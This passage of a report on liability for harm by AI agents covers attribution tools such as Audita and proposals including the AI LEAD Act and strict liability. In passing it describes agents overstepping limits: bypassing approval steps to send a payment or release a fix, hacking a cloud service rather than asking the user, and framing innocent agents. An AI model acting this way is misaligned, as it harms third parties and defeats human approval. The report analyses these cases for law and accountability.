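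Unlike a purely causal score, these findings protect the client, but they depend on who wrote the duties. The model developer can't be culpable here, however careless it was, because nobody registered a duty for it. If the companies had required confirmation only above $100,000, the firm would not be culpable either. In Du and Chen's simulations, changing only the duty standard left the causes the same but flipped 69.8% of culpability findings.

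### How well did Audita perform?

Du and Chen first tested Audita on a group of AI agents solving school mathematics problems. One agent planned, three worked on the answer, one combined their answers and one checked the result. The researchers inserted faults and compared each method's responsibility scores with the correct scores. The table gives the average error, so lower is better.

| Method | Error |
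|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.589 |
| Single-step replay | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with an answer key | 0.170 |
| Audita without an answer key | 0.159 |

Audita had the lowest error, even without being given the right answers to the problems. But without duties it did no better than single-step replay, so its advantage over that method came entirely from including duties. The supposedly correct scores were also based on Du and Chen's own definition of responsibility, which includes duties, and this put methods without them at a disadvantage. The Shapley value still came fairly close, and it beat Audita by 0.041 to 0.111 when a smaller model ran the agents.

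The experiment also showed how often naming a single culprit can leave out another. Across three sets of problems, 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 failures had joint causes. In each of these, an agent gave a wrong answer, and the agent that combined the answers failed in its duty to keep the error out of the result. If the combining agent had not been given that duty, many of these failures would probably have had one culprit.

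Du and Chen created CulpaBench, which simulates physical accidents involving robots that work near people. They based most of its accident types on 42 public records of real robot accidents. Audita's error was zero on all five main types. It also assigned no blame in 300 simulated accidents that had no culprit. Model judges named a culprit in all 300, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". The judges used Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, so newer models might be better at recognizing blameless accidents.

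Audita's perfect scores show that the software correctly applies its own definitions of causation and duty, but not that a court would agree with its findings. Du and Chen designed both the method and the accidents, and although they calculated the correct answers with separate code, that code used the same definitions. They also included accidents in which either of two commands was enough to cause the harm. They found none like this in the real records, where every harm that involved several failures required all of them together, as in the deposit case.

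Audita has no clear advantage when investigators have only an ordinary log. On Who&When, whose logs can't be replayed, a version of Audita that only read the logs named the right agent in 40.8% of cases. Model judges using the same model scored between 41.3% and 51.1%.

### What do Audita's guarantees assume?

A malicious agent can make an innocent party a genuine cause of harm. For example, it could misbehave only after receiving a routine message from another agent, so the harm would not have happened without that message. In all 600 attacks that Du and Chen simulated, an innocent agent became a cause, but Audita never found that agent culpable. They proved that Audita can find a party culpable only if the party's own signed conduct, or its failure to act, breached a registered duty.

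This guarantee assumes that investigators can replay the system exactly, that the record includes every influence between the parties, and that nobody has stolen a signing key. Many real incidents would not meet all three conditions. With a hosted model, Audita can offer only a statistical estimate. Audita also can't account for anything outside the record, such as a phone call. In one test where agents did 31% of their coordination outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but didn't assign anyone more blame than they deserved.

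A stolen key would be more dangerous because the thief could sign messages as someone else. PocketOS's misplaced access token shows how easily credentials can end up in the wrong place. A court would need evidence of who controlled a key before treating a signature as proof of what that party did.

### Why a record can't reveal every harmful error

Even a complete and authentic record has a limit. Du and Chen proved that, wherever honest mistakes are possible, no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. The proof is short:

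1. Suppose an agent follows all its duties but makes an honest mistake that causes harm.
2. A standard that clears every dutiful agent must clear this one.
3. A standard that catches every harmful error must find a breach by the same agent.
4. No standard can do both.

This could happen in the deposit case if the client's letter about her new account got lost in the mail. The records tool would correctly return the newest number its company had received, but that number would be wrong. The record would look the same as if the client had never changed accounts. To detect the error, an investigator would have to know the client's real account number, which the record doesn't contain.

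Du and Chen also proved a stronger result for tasks in which a dutiful agent could produce a consistent record for any answer, right or wrong. For such tasks, a standard that met both goals would have to determine which answers were correct, so the auditor would in effect have to solve the agents' task. Better signatures or more detailed logs can't remove this limit if they add no information about the right answer.

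Clearing the records company in the lost-letter case may be the right result for negligence claims, because an honest mistake isn't necessarily careless. The company's registered duty might still have been too weak. A court could hear from the client, examine her bank statements and ask whether the company should have confirmed old account numbers periodically.

### What could a court use?

Signed messages could help a court establish which company supplied the wrong account number. Replays could test claims about what would have happened otherwise. For example, if the model developer argued that a more carefully trained model would have made the same payment, an expert could replay the trajectory with other models. The expert should report how many replays they ran, how closely unedited replays matched the original and whether they used the same model version and tools. The other side's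 expert could then repeat the test.

Naming the faulty agent may not identify the company at fault. Most of these benchmarks test whether tools can pick out the faulty agent within one system. If a planning agent and a checking agent shared a builder and a model, blaming the checker would not show whether the builder's instructions or the developer's model had failed. It is also unresolved whether Cursor's instructions or Anthropic's model failed in the PocketOS case.

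A court also shouldn't treat a benchmark score as the probability that a tool is right about a particular incident. Opus 5's 82% score comes from a few logs of failed tasks, each with a known culprit, whereas the parties in a lawsuit may disagree about whether anyone was at fault. A model judge's output could help an investigator decide which steps to read first, but it is poor evidence that anyone was careless.

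Audita's findings on breach would be useful only if the registered duties matched what the law required. Companies can't lower the standard of care they legally owe the client by registering weak duties among themselves. Audita's degrees of responsibility wouldn't help the court divide the $90,000 either, because the firm and the records company would both have a degree of 1.

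## What new liability rules have been proposed, and who would pay when nobody was careless?

When every company behind an agent takes reasonable care and the agent still does harm, negligence law leaves the loss with the injured person. Some proposed liability rules would change that, while others would only make carelessness easier to prove.

The deposit case could happen even if nobody was careless. Suppose again that the client's letter about her new account got lost in the mail, so the records company wasn't careless. Suppose also that the model developer and the agent builder had tested the agent on thousands of payments, and it had always waited for approval. The firm had left the confirmation step on. But the employee who approves payments was away that day, and the agent found an unexpected way to send the $90,000 without approval.

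IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar incident, in which a coding agent needed approval from a company's head of engineering to release a bug fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the restriction and released the fix.

The paper summarizes discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company employees, including staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They considered a hypothetical case in which a user, Alice, asks an agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. Alice has told it to ask before taking any high-impact action. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. In its written reasoning, the agent notes that it would normally consult Alice, but she is asleep and the class may fill up. The hack disrupts the cloud company and exposes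 other customers' data, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft.

The group thought it possible that everyone in this case had taken reasonable care. Even if someone had been careless, the victims might lose a negligence claim, because a court could find that the company that built the agent owed no duty to strangers, or that hacking was too remote a result of offering a personal assistant. Liability rules matter more to the people whose data leaked than to the client in the deposit case, because she could rely on her contract with the property firm, while they had no contract with Alice or the agent's builder.

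### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. The original deposit case has this problem because three companies were careless, and it is hard to decide how much each one's carelessness matters. Thompson thought that people should still answer for their own contributions, which is roughly what comparative fault requires.

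The case where nobody was careless is closer to the "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. Matthias argued that the people who make and operate learning machines can't predict or control them well enough to deserve blame for everything the machines do. The machines can't deserve blame either, which leaves some harms that nobody deserves blame for.

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard, for example, argued in 2021 that existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Another common reply is that a company is responsible for choosing to release a system it can't fully predict. Some members of the Singapore group similarly argued that, because agents are known to behave unpredictably, the companies and users involved had foreseen and accepted the risk.

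This reply is a better argument for making companies pay than for blaming them. A railway isn't careless just because it knows that it will have an occasional accident however well it maintains its trains. The law can still require a company to pay for accidents it couldn't reasonably have prevented, so victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish warned of a different danger, that blame will fall on the nearest human. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Her examples included the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who took much of the blame for failures in complex automated systems they only partly controlled. In the deposit case, the nearest human might be an employee who approves 200 payments a day and misses one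 wrong number.

Contracts can have the same effect. In the Singapore example, the terms of use make Alice responsible for everything the agent does, even though she told it to ask first. Burgess's downstream principle also moves responsibility toward the agent's owner and end user. Yet Burgess warns against looking for a human scapegoat, because an agent's decision may not be traceable to any particular person.

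### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao would keep liability based mainly on fault but give courts a method for finding it. A court would pick out the harmful step in the agent's log and consider four questions:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
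4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting a third party?

If the agent pursued the user's goal by unauthorized means, as in the Davos sponsorship, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor who chooses a harmful method. The user would generally not be liable, but the developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments could be. If the agent replaced the user's goal with a new one, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from the job so complete that the employer is no longer responsible. The developer would then be strictly liable for a defective design. Yao's example is a chatbot companion that drifts into encouraging self-harm.

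To meet the standard, an agent would have to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose its sources and uncertainty, check during a run that it was still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. If a company's logs were missing or inadequate, a court could treat that as evidence of a defective design and make the company disprove the claim. A user who knowingly turned off confirmations could bear part of the fault, but vague permission for the agent to act on its own wouldn't excuse the developer for everything that followed.

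The main advantage of this approach is that a court could check the software and its logs for a safeguard, without judging whether a model's output was reasonable. But a safeguard can exist and do little good. Yao accepts that people may get used to clicking through confirmations, and proposes experiments to test this. A badly designed confirmation step would also put an employee in Elish's crumple zone.

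An unauthorized means is also hard to distinguish from a new goal. The agent that attacked the software maintainer Shambaugh might have been trying to get its code accepted, or it might have been pursuing a new goal of retaliation. Liability would depend on fault under the first description and be strict under the second. Yao deals with this by classifying each stage of the incident separately, but the parties could still disagree about any stage.

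In the version of the deposit case where nobody was careless, the payment was a means to the client's goal, so liability would depend on fault. If the builder and the firm had acted reasonably, the client would recover nothing. Yao recognizes that other systems, such as compulsory insurance or no-fault funds, are better at paying victims when nobody liable has enough money. Those systems would also be useful here, where nobody is liable.

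The duties of care proposed in two US Senate drafts have a similar limit. They would help people harmed by carelessness, but a company that has taken reasonable care has fulfilled its duty. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms in a draft that would also override state AI laws.

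### Presuming what the victim can't prove

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have kept liability based on fault but made causation easier to prove. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, and that the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. If the breach had probably influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did, unless the defendant proved otherwise. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the breach's influence was excessively difficult to prove.

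Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed it had been careless.

In the original deposit case, the client could have used the presumption against the agent builder. Once she proved that the builder should have required confirmation for large payments, she would not have had to prove how that failure affected the agent's behavior. The presumption would not have helped her if nobody was careless, because it only linked proven carelessness to what the AI did.

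The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The debate revived after agents broke into outside organizations' systems in 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in how people and businesses are protected from AI companies' experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has maintained that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents. But that Act mainly regulates how companies behave and doesn't give an injured person a general right to compensation. The EU's new product liability rules do give a right to compensation, but they cover products that companies have put on the market or into service, so an agent that escapes during a test may fall outside them.

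Srinivasan considers a presumption for systems in which a coordinating agent picks other companies' agents and gives them work. A court would presume that the coordinating agent's developer was primarily responsible, and the developer could try to rebut this. The other two options Srinivasan gives legislators are joint and several liability and proportional fault. Srinivasan also proposes that the law require a log at every handoff, recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced.

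Suppose the property firm's agent had asked a records agent from another company for the account number. The client might not know that the second agent exists, but she can find out who built the firm's agent. The builder could then use the handoff logs to show that the records agent supplied the wrong number. The presumption would also give the builder a reason to refuse to work with agents that don't keep such logs.

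The objection is that the coordinating agent's developer may be a small company that did nothing wrong, while a much larger company supplied the agent that failed. How much this matters depends on what would rebut the presumption. If the developer could rebut it by proving that it took reasonable care, the client would still bear the loss when nobody was careless. If the developer could rebut it only by showing that someone else was responsible, the developer would bear that loss, and the presumption would work like strict liability.

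### The AI LEAD Act and defective agents

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. People could sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. After the Hugging Face break-in, Axios still named the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images, as the main AI-specific federal law.

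The bill would help the client in ways that existing product liability law doesn't. It covers "financial or reputational injury", so she could claim her $90,000 and Shambaugh could claim for the blog post. It defines "developer" broadly enough to include both the model developer and the agent builder. It would also bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which might remove the caps that leave the property firm with most of the loss.

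To claim careless design, the client would normally have to propose a reasonable alternative, such as a confirmation step that a customer can't switch off. A court could also infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Similarly, Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data.

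The bill's treatment of the deployer is harder to defend. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it. Switching off a confirmation step would not count as a substantial modification if the builder had reasonably expected customers to do so. As long as the builder was in court and able to pay, the firm could have the claim against it under the bill dismissed. The client might still sue the firm under state law, but her remaining claim under the bill would be against the builder, even though the firm had switched off a working check.

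If the builder was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the firm would have to pay what the builder owed. This protects the client at the firm's expense, because the firm's right to reimbursement from the builder may be worth nothing.

When nobody was careless, the client would rely on the bill's strict liability clause, which applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so the builder couldn't argue that evading the approval step wasn't part of the agent's design. But the client would still have to prove that the agent was defective and unreasonably dangerous. If the agent misdirects one payment in 10,000 and human employees misdirect one in 2,000, a court could decide that the agent's failures are too rare to make it defective.

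Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, criticizes the bill for blaming chatbots for teenagers' deaths when no court had yet decided who was liable. It also notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Companies have reason to object to this too, because they might owe damages under rules that did not exist when they sold the agent.

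The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state bill that would also treat the most advanced models as products. According to its summary, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, with shares based on each one's "actual contribution to the harm". That phrase would not settle the original deposit case, because each company's carelessness was necessary for the whole $90,000 loss.

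### Strict liability without a defect

Strict liability that doesn't require a defect would cover more of the harms that happen despite reasonable care. The strongest such proposal in Congress is the SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft as making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. On 4 December 2026 it was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

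The rule fits the Singapore example well. The cloud company and its customers did not choose Alice's agent and had no say in its safeguards. They would have to show that the model had acted against them in a way nobody intended, but they would not have to show which company should have prevented it.

The deposit case is less clear. The client is a third party relative to the model developer, but a court might not consider a payment to the wrong account an action "against" her. If it did, the developer could have to pay even in the original case, where the firm had switched off the check and the developer had not been careless. That would be hard to justify unless the developer could recover the money from the careless companies. The Singapore group noted that model developers have the most influence over a model's basic behavior but know little about how others will use it.

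Representative Lori Trahan has proposed another draft, the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that it would clarify developers' liability for harm by agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. A bipartisan group of senators also wants civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

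The law professor Gabriel Weil made the best-known academic case for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil mainly argues that courts judge negligence by looking for specific precautions a company should have taken, but making advanced AI safe may require research that a company could skip without any court finding it careless.

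Suppose that, despite all reasonable care, one $90,000 deposit return in 10,000 goes to the wrong account, an average loss of $9 per return. The developer pays none of this under negligence law but all of it under strict liability. Strict liability therefore lets the developer gain from any research that fixes the problem for less than $9 per return. It also gives the developer a reason to withdraw the agent from uses where the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

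The most common objection is that strict liability would hold back innovation. But according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. If an agent saves the firm $30 of work on each return and the developer charges $2, the developer can raise the price to $11 to cover the expected losses, and the firm still saves $19. The objection is stronger when many of the benefits go to people who don't pay for the product, as with a scientific discovery, because the developer can't recover its costs from them. It is also stronger when nobody can estimate the losses well enough to set a price.

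Weil also proposes a way to deal with disasters too large for any company to pay for. A court could award punitive damages in smaller cases that showed such a disaster was possible. Suppose a type of failure is expected to cause ten ordinary accidents and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion, so a court would add $100 million to the damages for each accident. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the chance of such a disaster.

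American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the third Restatement, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Using an agent to return deposits fails both parts of that test, so Weil's argument applies mainly to the most advanced systems. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful.

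The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill for states applies only to catastrophic harms from frontier models, so it would not cover the client's $90,000. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. The bill would also void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability, and give people six years to sue after discovering their injury.

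A more unusual proposal would leave the liability with whoever the agent worked for. Vicarious liability doesn't currently cover agents, because software can't commit a legal wrong. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* therefore argues for giving agents legal duties of their own. If an agent had a duty to respect approval steps, evading an approval step would be a breach, and the property firm would have to pay even if it had been careful. The client could then claim against the company she already dealt with, but courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable behavior for software and whether an agent works for the firm, the builder or both.

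### What did the Singapore group think of strict liability?

The Singapore group did not agree on a rule. Most members thought existing law could handle many cases, although some thought proving what went wrong inside an agent was harder than anything courts had dealt with before.

Some members saw a useful comparison in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case about a reservoir that burst and flooded a neighbor's mine. The case led to a rule that people who keep something dangerous on their land must pay if it escapes and causes damage, even if they weren't careless. An agent that hacks another company's servers has, in a sense, escaped. Other members were reluctant to call agents dangerous things.

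Strict liability was attractive because it would be simple for the victim. The law could make a defined set of companies liable and require one of them, chosen for its wealth or its closeness to the harm, to pay first. That company would then seek contributions from the others, based partly on how much each controlled. The victim would not have to wait while experts argued about training data and software design. However, the group thought it would be hard to decide which companies to include and which should pay first.

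Its members also worried about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. The worry is reasonable when applied to users, because the property firm has less reason to leave its confirmation step on if the model developer always pays. Comparative fault can reduce this problem by making a careless firm bear part of the loss.

The argument is weaker for developers. Some members feared that strict liability would discourage testing because it would treat companies that invest in testing the same as those that don't. But a company that tests well should cause fewer accidents. If better testing cut the rate of misdirected deposits from three in 10,000 to one, the developer's expected liability would fall from $27 to $9 per return, even though a court would give it no credit for having been careful.

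The fear of unlimited liability is more serious, because an agent's mistake can spread from one company to many others. The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. Under a one-step limit, the cloud company in Alice's case could recover its losses, but the customers whose identities were stolen might recover nothing because the harm reached them through the cloud company.

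### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance would require companies that build or use agents to insure against the harm those agents cause. A compensation fund would pay victims from a levy. If one deposit return in 10,000 goes wrong despite reasonable care, a levy of $9 on each return would cover the losses, but not administrative costs. Since 1988, the United States has similarly used a tax on vaccines to compensate people for certain vaccine injuries.

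A fund could pay the client quickly, without anyone having to decide whether the records company or the builder was to blame. It would also protect her if the liable company was insolvent. Insurers have begun to sell policies for AI risks, and Yao mentions one that HSB, part of Munich Re, introduced for small businesses in March 2026. But voluntary insurance protects victims only when companies buy it.

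The main objection is again moral hazard, because a flat levy costs a careful firm as much as a careless one. Yao suggests that insurers charge less for agents with confirmation steps and good logs, and more for those without them. A fund could also pay the victim first and then recover the money from any company that had been careless.

Supporters of a fund have to justify compensating people harmed by agents but not people harmed by other people. If an employee had sent the deposit to the same wrong account without being careless, the client would have lost just as much but would have no claim on the fund. The distinction is easier to defend for harms that only agents are likely to cause, such as Alice's agent hacking a server to book a class.

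### How would each proposal treat the deposit case?

The table compares the original case, in which the records company, the builder and the firm were careless, with the version in which nobody was. It leaves out the client's contract with the firm and assumes that every company can pay. For Yao's framework and the withdrawn Directive, it also assumes that the law allows claims for purely financial loss.

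| Proposal | What the client must prove | Original case: who pays first | Original case: who pays in the end | Nobody careless: who pays first | Nobody careless: who pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao's framework | Carelessness, mainly from the log | Any careless company | The careless companies | Nobody | The client bears the loss |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Carelessness, and that the agent's action caused the loss | The builder or the firm | The careless companies | Nobody | The client bears the loss |
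| Srinivasan's presumption | That the builder's agent coordinated the work and the loss resulted | The builder | The careless companies, if the builder can prove their part | The builder, unless proof of care rebuts the presumption | The builder or the client |
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or a dangerous defect | The builder | The builder, less any contribution under state law | The builder, if the agent was defective | The builder or the client |
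| Legal duties for agents | That the agent breached a duty while working for the firm | The firm, if trusting the record was a breach | The careless companies | The firm | The firm |
| SAFE AI Act draft | An unintended action against a third party | The model developer | The model developer, less any contribution | The model developer | The model developer |
| Weil's strict liability | Harm from the special dangers of advanced AI | Any careless company, under ordinary negligence law | The careless companies | The model developer, if its system is advanced enough | The model developer |
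| Compulsory insurance or a fund | That an agent caused the loss | The insurer or fund | The careless companies, if the insurer or fund pursues them | The insurer or fund | Those who pay the premiums or levies |

Weil's rule treats the two losses differently because their causes differ. A stale record could mislead any payment software, so it isn't a special danger of advanced AI. An agent that evades a safeguard is much closer to the danger Weil has in mind.

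### What the disagreements are about

Yao and Weil disagree mainly about incentives. Yao's standard works well if companies can prevent most harm with known safeguards, because a court can check whether those safeguards were in place. Weil's rule is more useful if the worst failures come from problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Investigators could help decide between them by counting, across many incidents, how often a confirmation step, a narrower permission or a better log would have prevented the harm. The PocketOS deletion would support Yao, since an undo period or a narrower token could have prevented most of the harm.

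The opposite approach is to offer companies immunity from liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes proposals that would do this for companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. Companies might then be more open about failures, because admitting one would not help anyone sue them. But this openness would come partly at the client's expense, because she would lose her claim.

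More data would not settle whether a careful company or an innocent victim should bear the loss. The argument for making the company pay is that it profits from the agent and can spread the cost across its customers, whereas the client loses $90,000 at once. The argument against is that the model developer may have earned a few cents from the payment, while the property firm saved an employee's time and the client got faster service. The Singapore group suggested that risk might be divided according to who benefits. In this case, that would favor making the property firm pay, or creating a fund to which everyone who benefits contributes.

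The cost of proof matters whatever one thinks about incentives and fairness. If an expert charged $40,000 to replay the agent's run, a claim for $90,000 might be worth bringing, but a claim for $900 would not, however careless the companies were. The Singapore group suggested simpler procedures for consumers, compulsory records and legal presumptions. These would help even under a purely fault-based rule, because the client can't tell from the missing money whether the firm switched off its confirmation step or the agent found a way around it.
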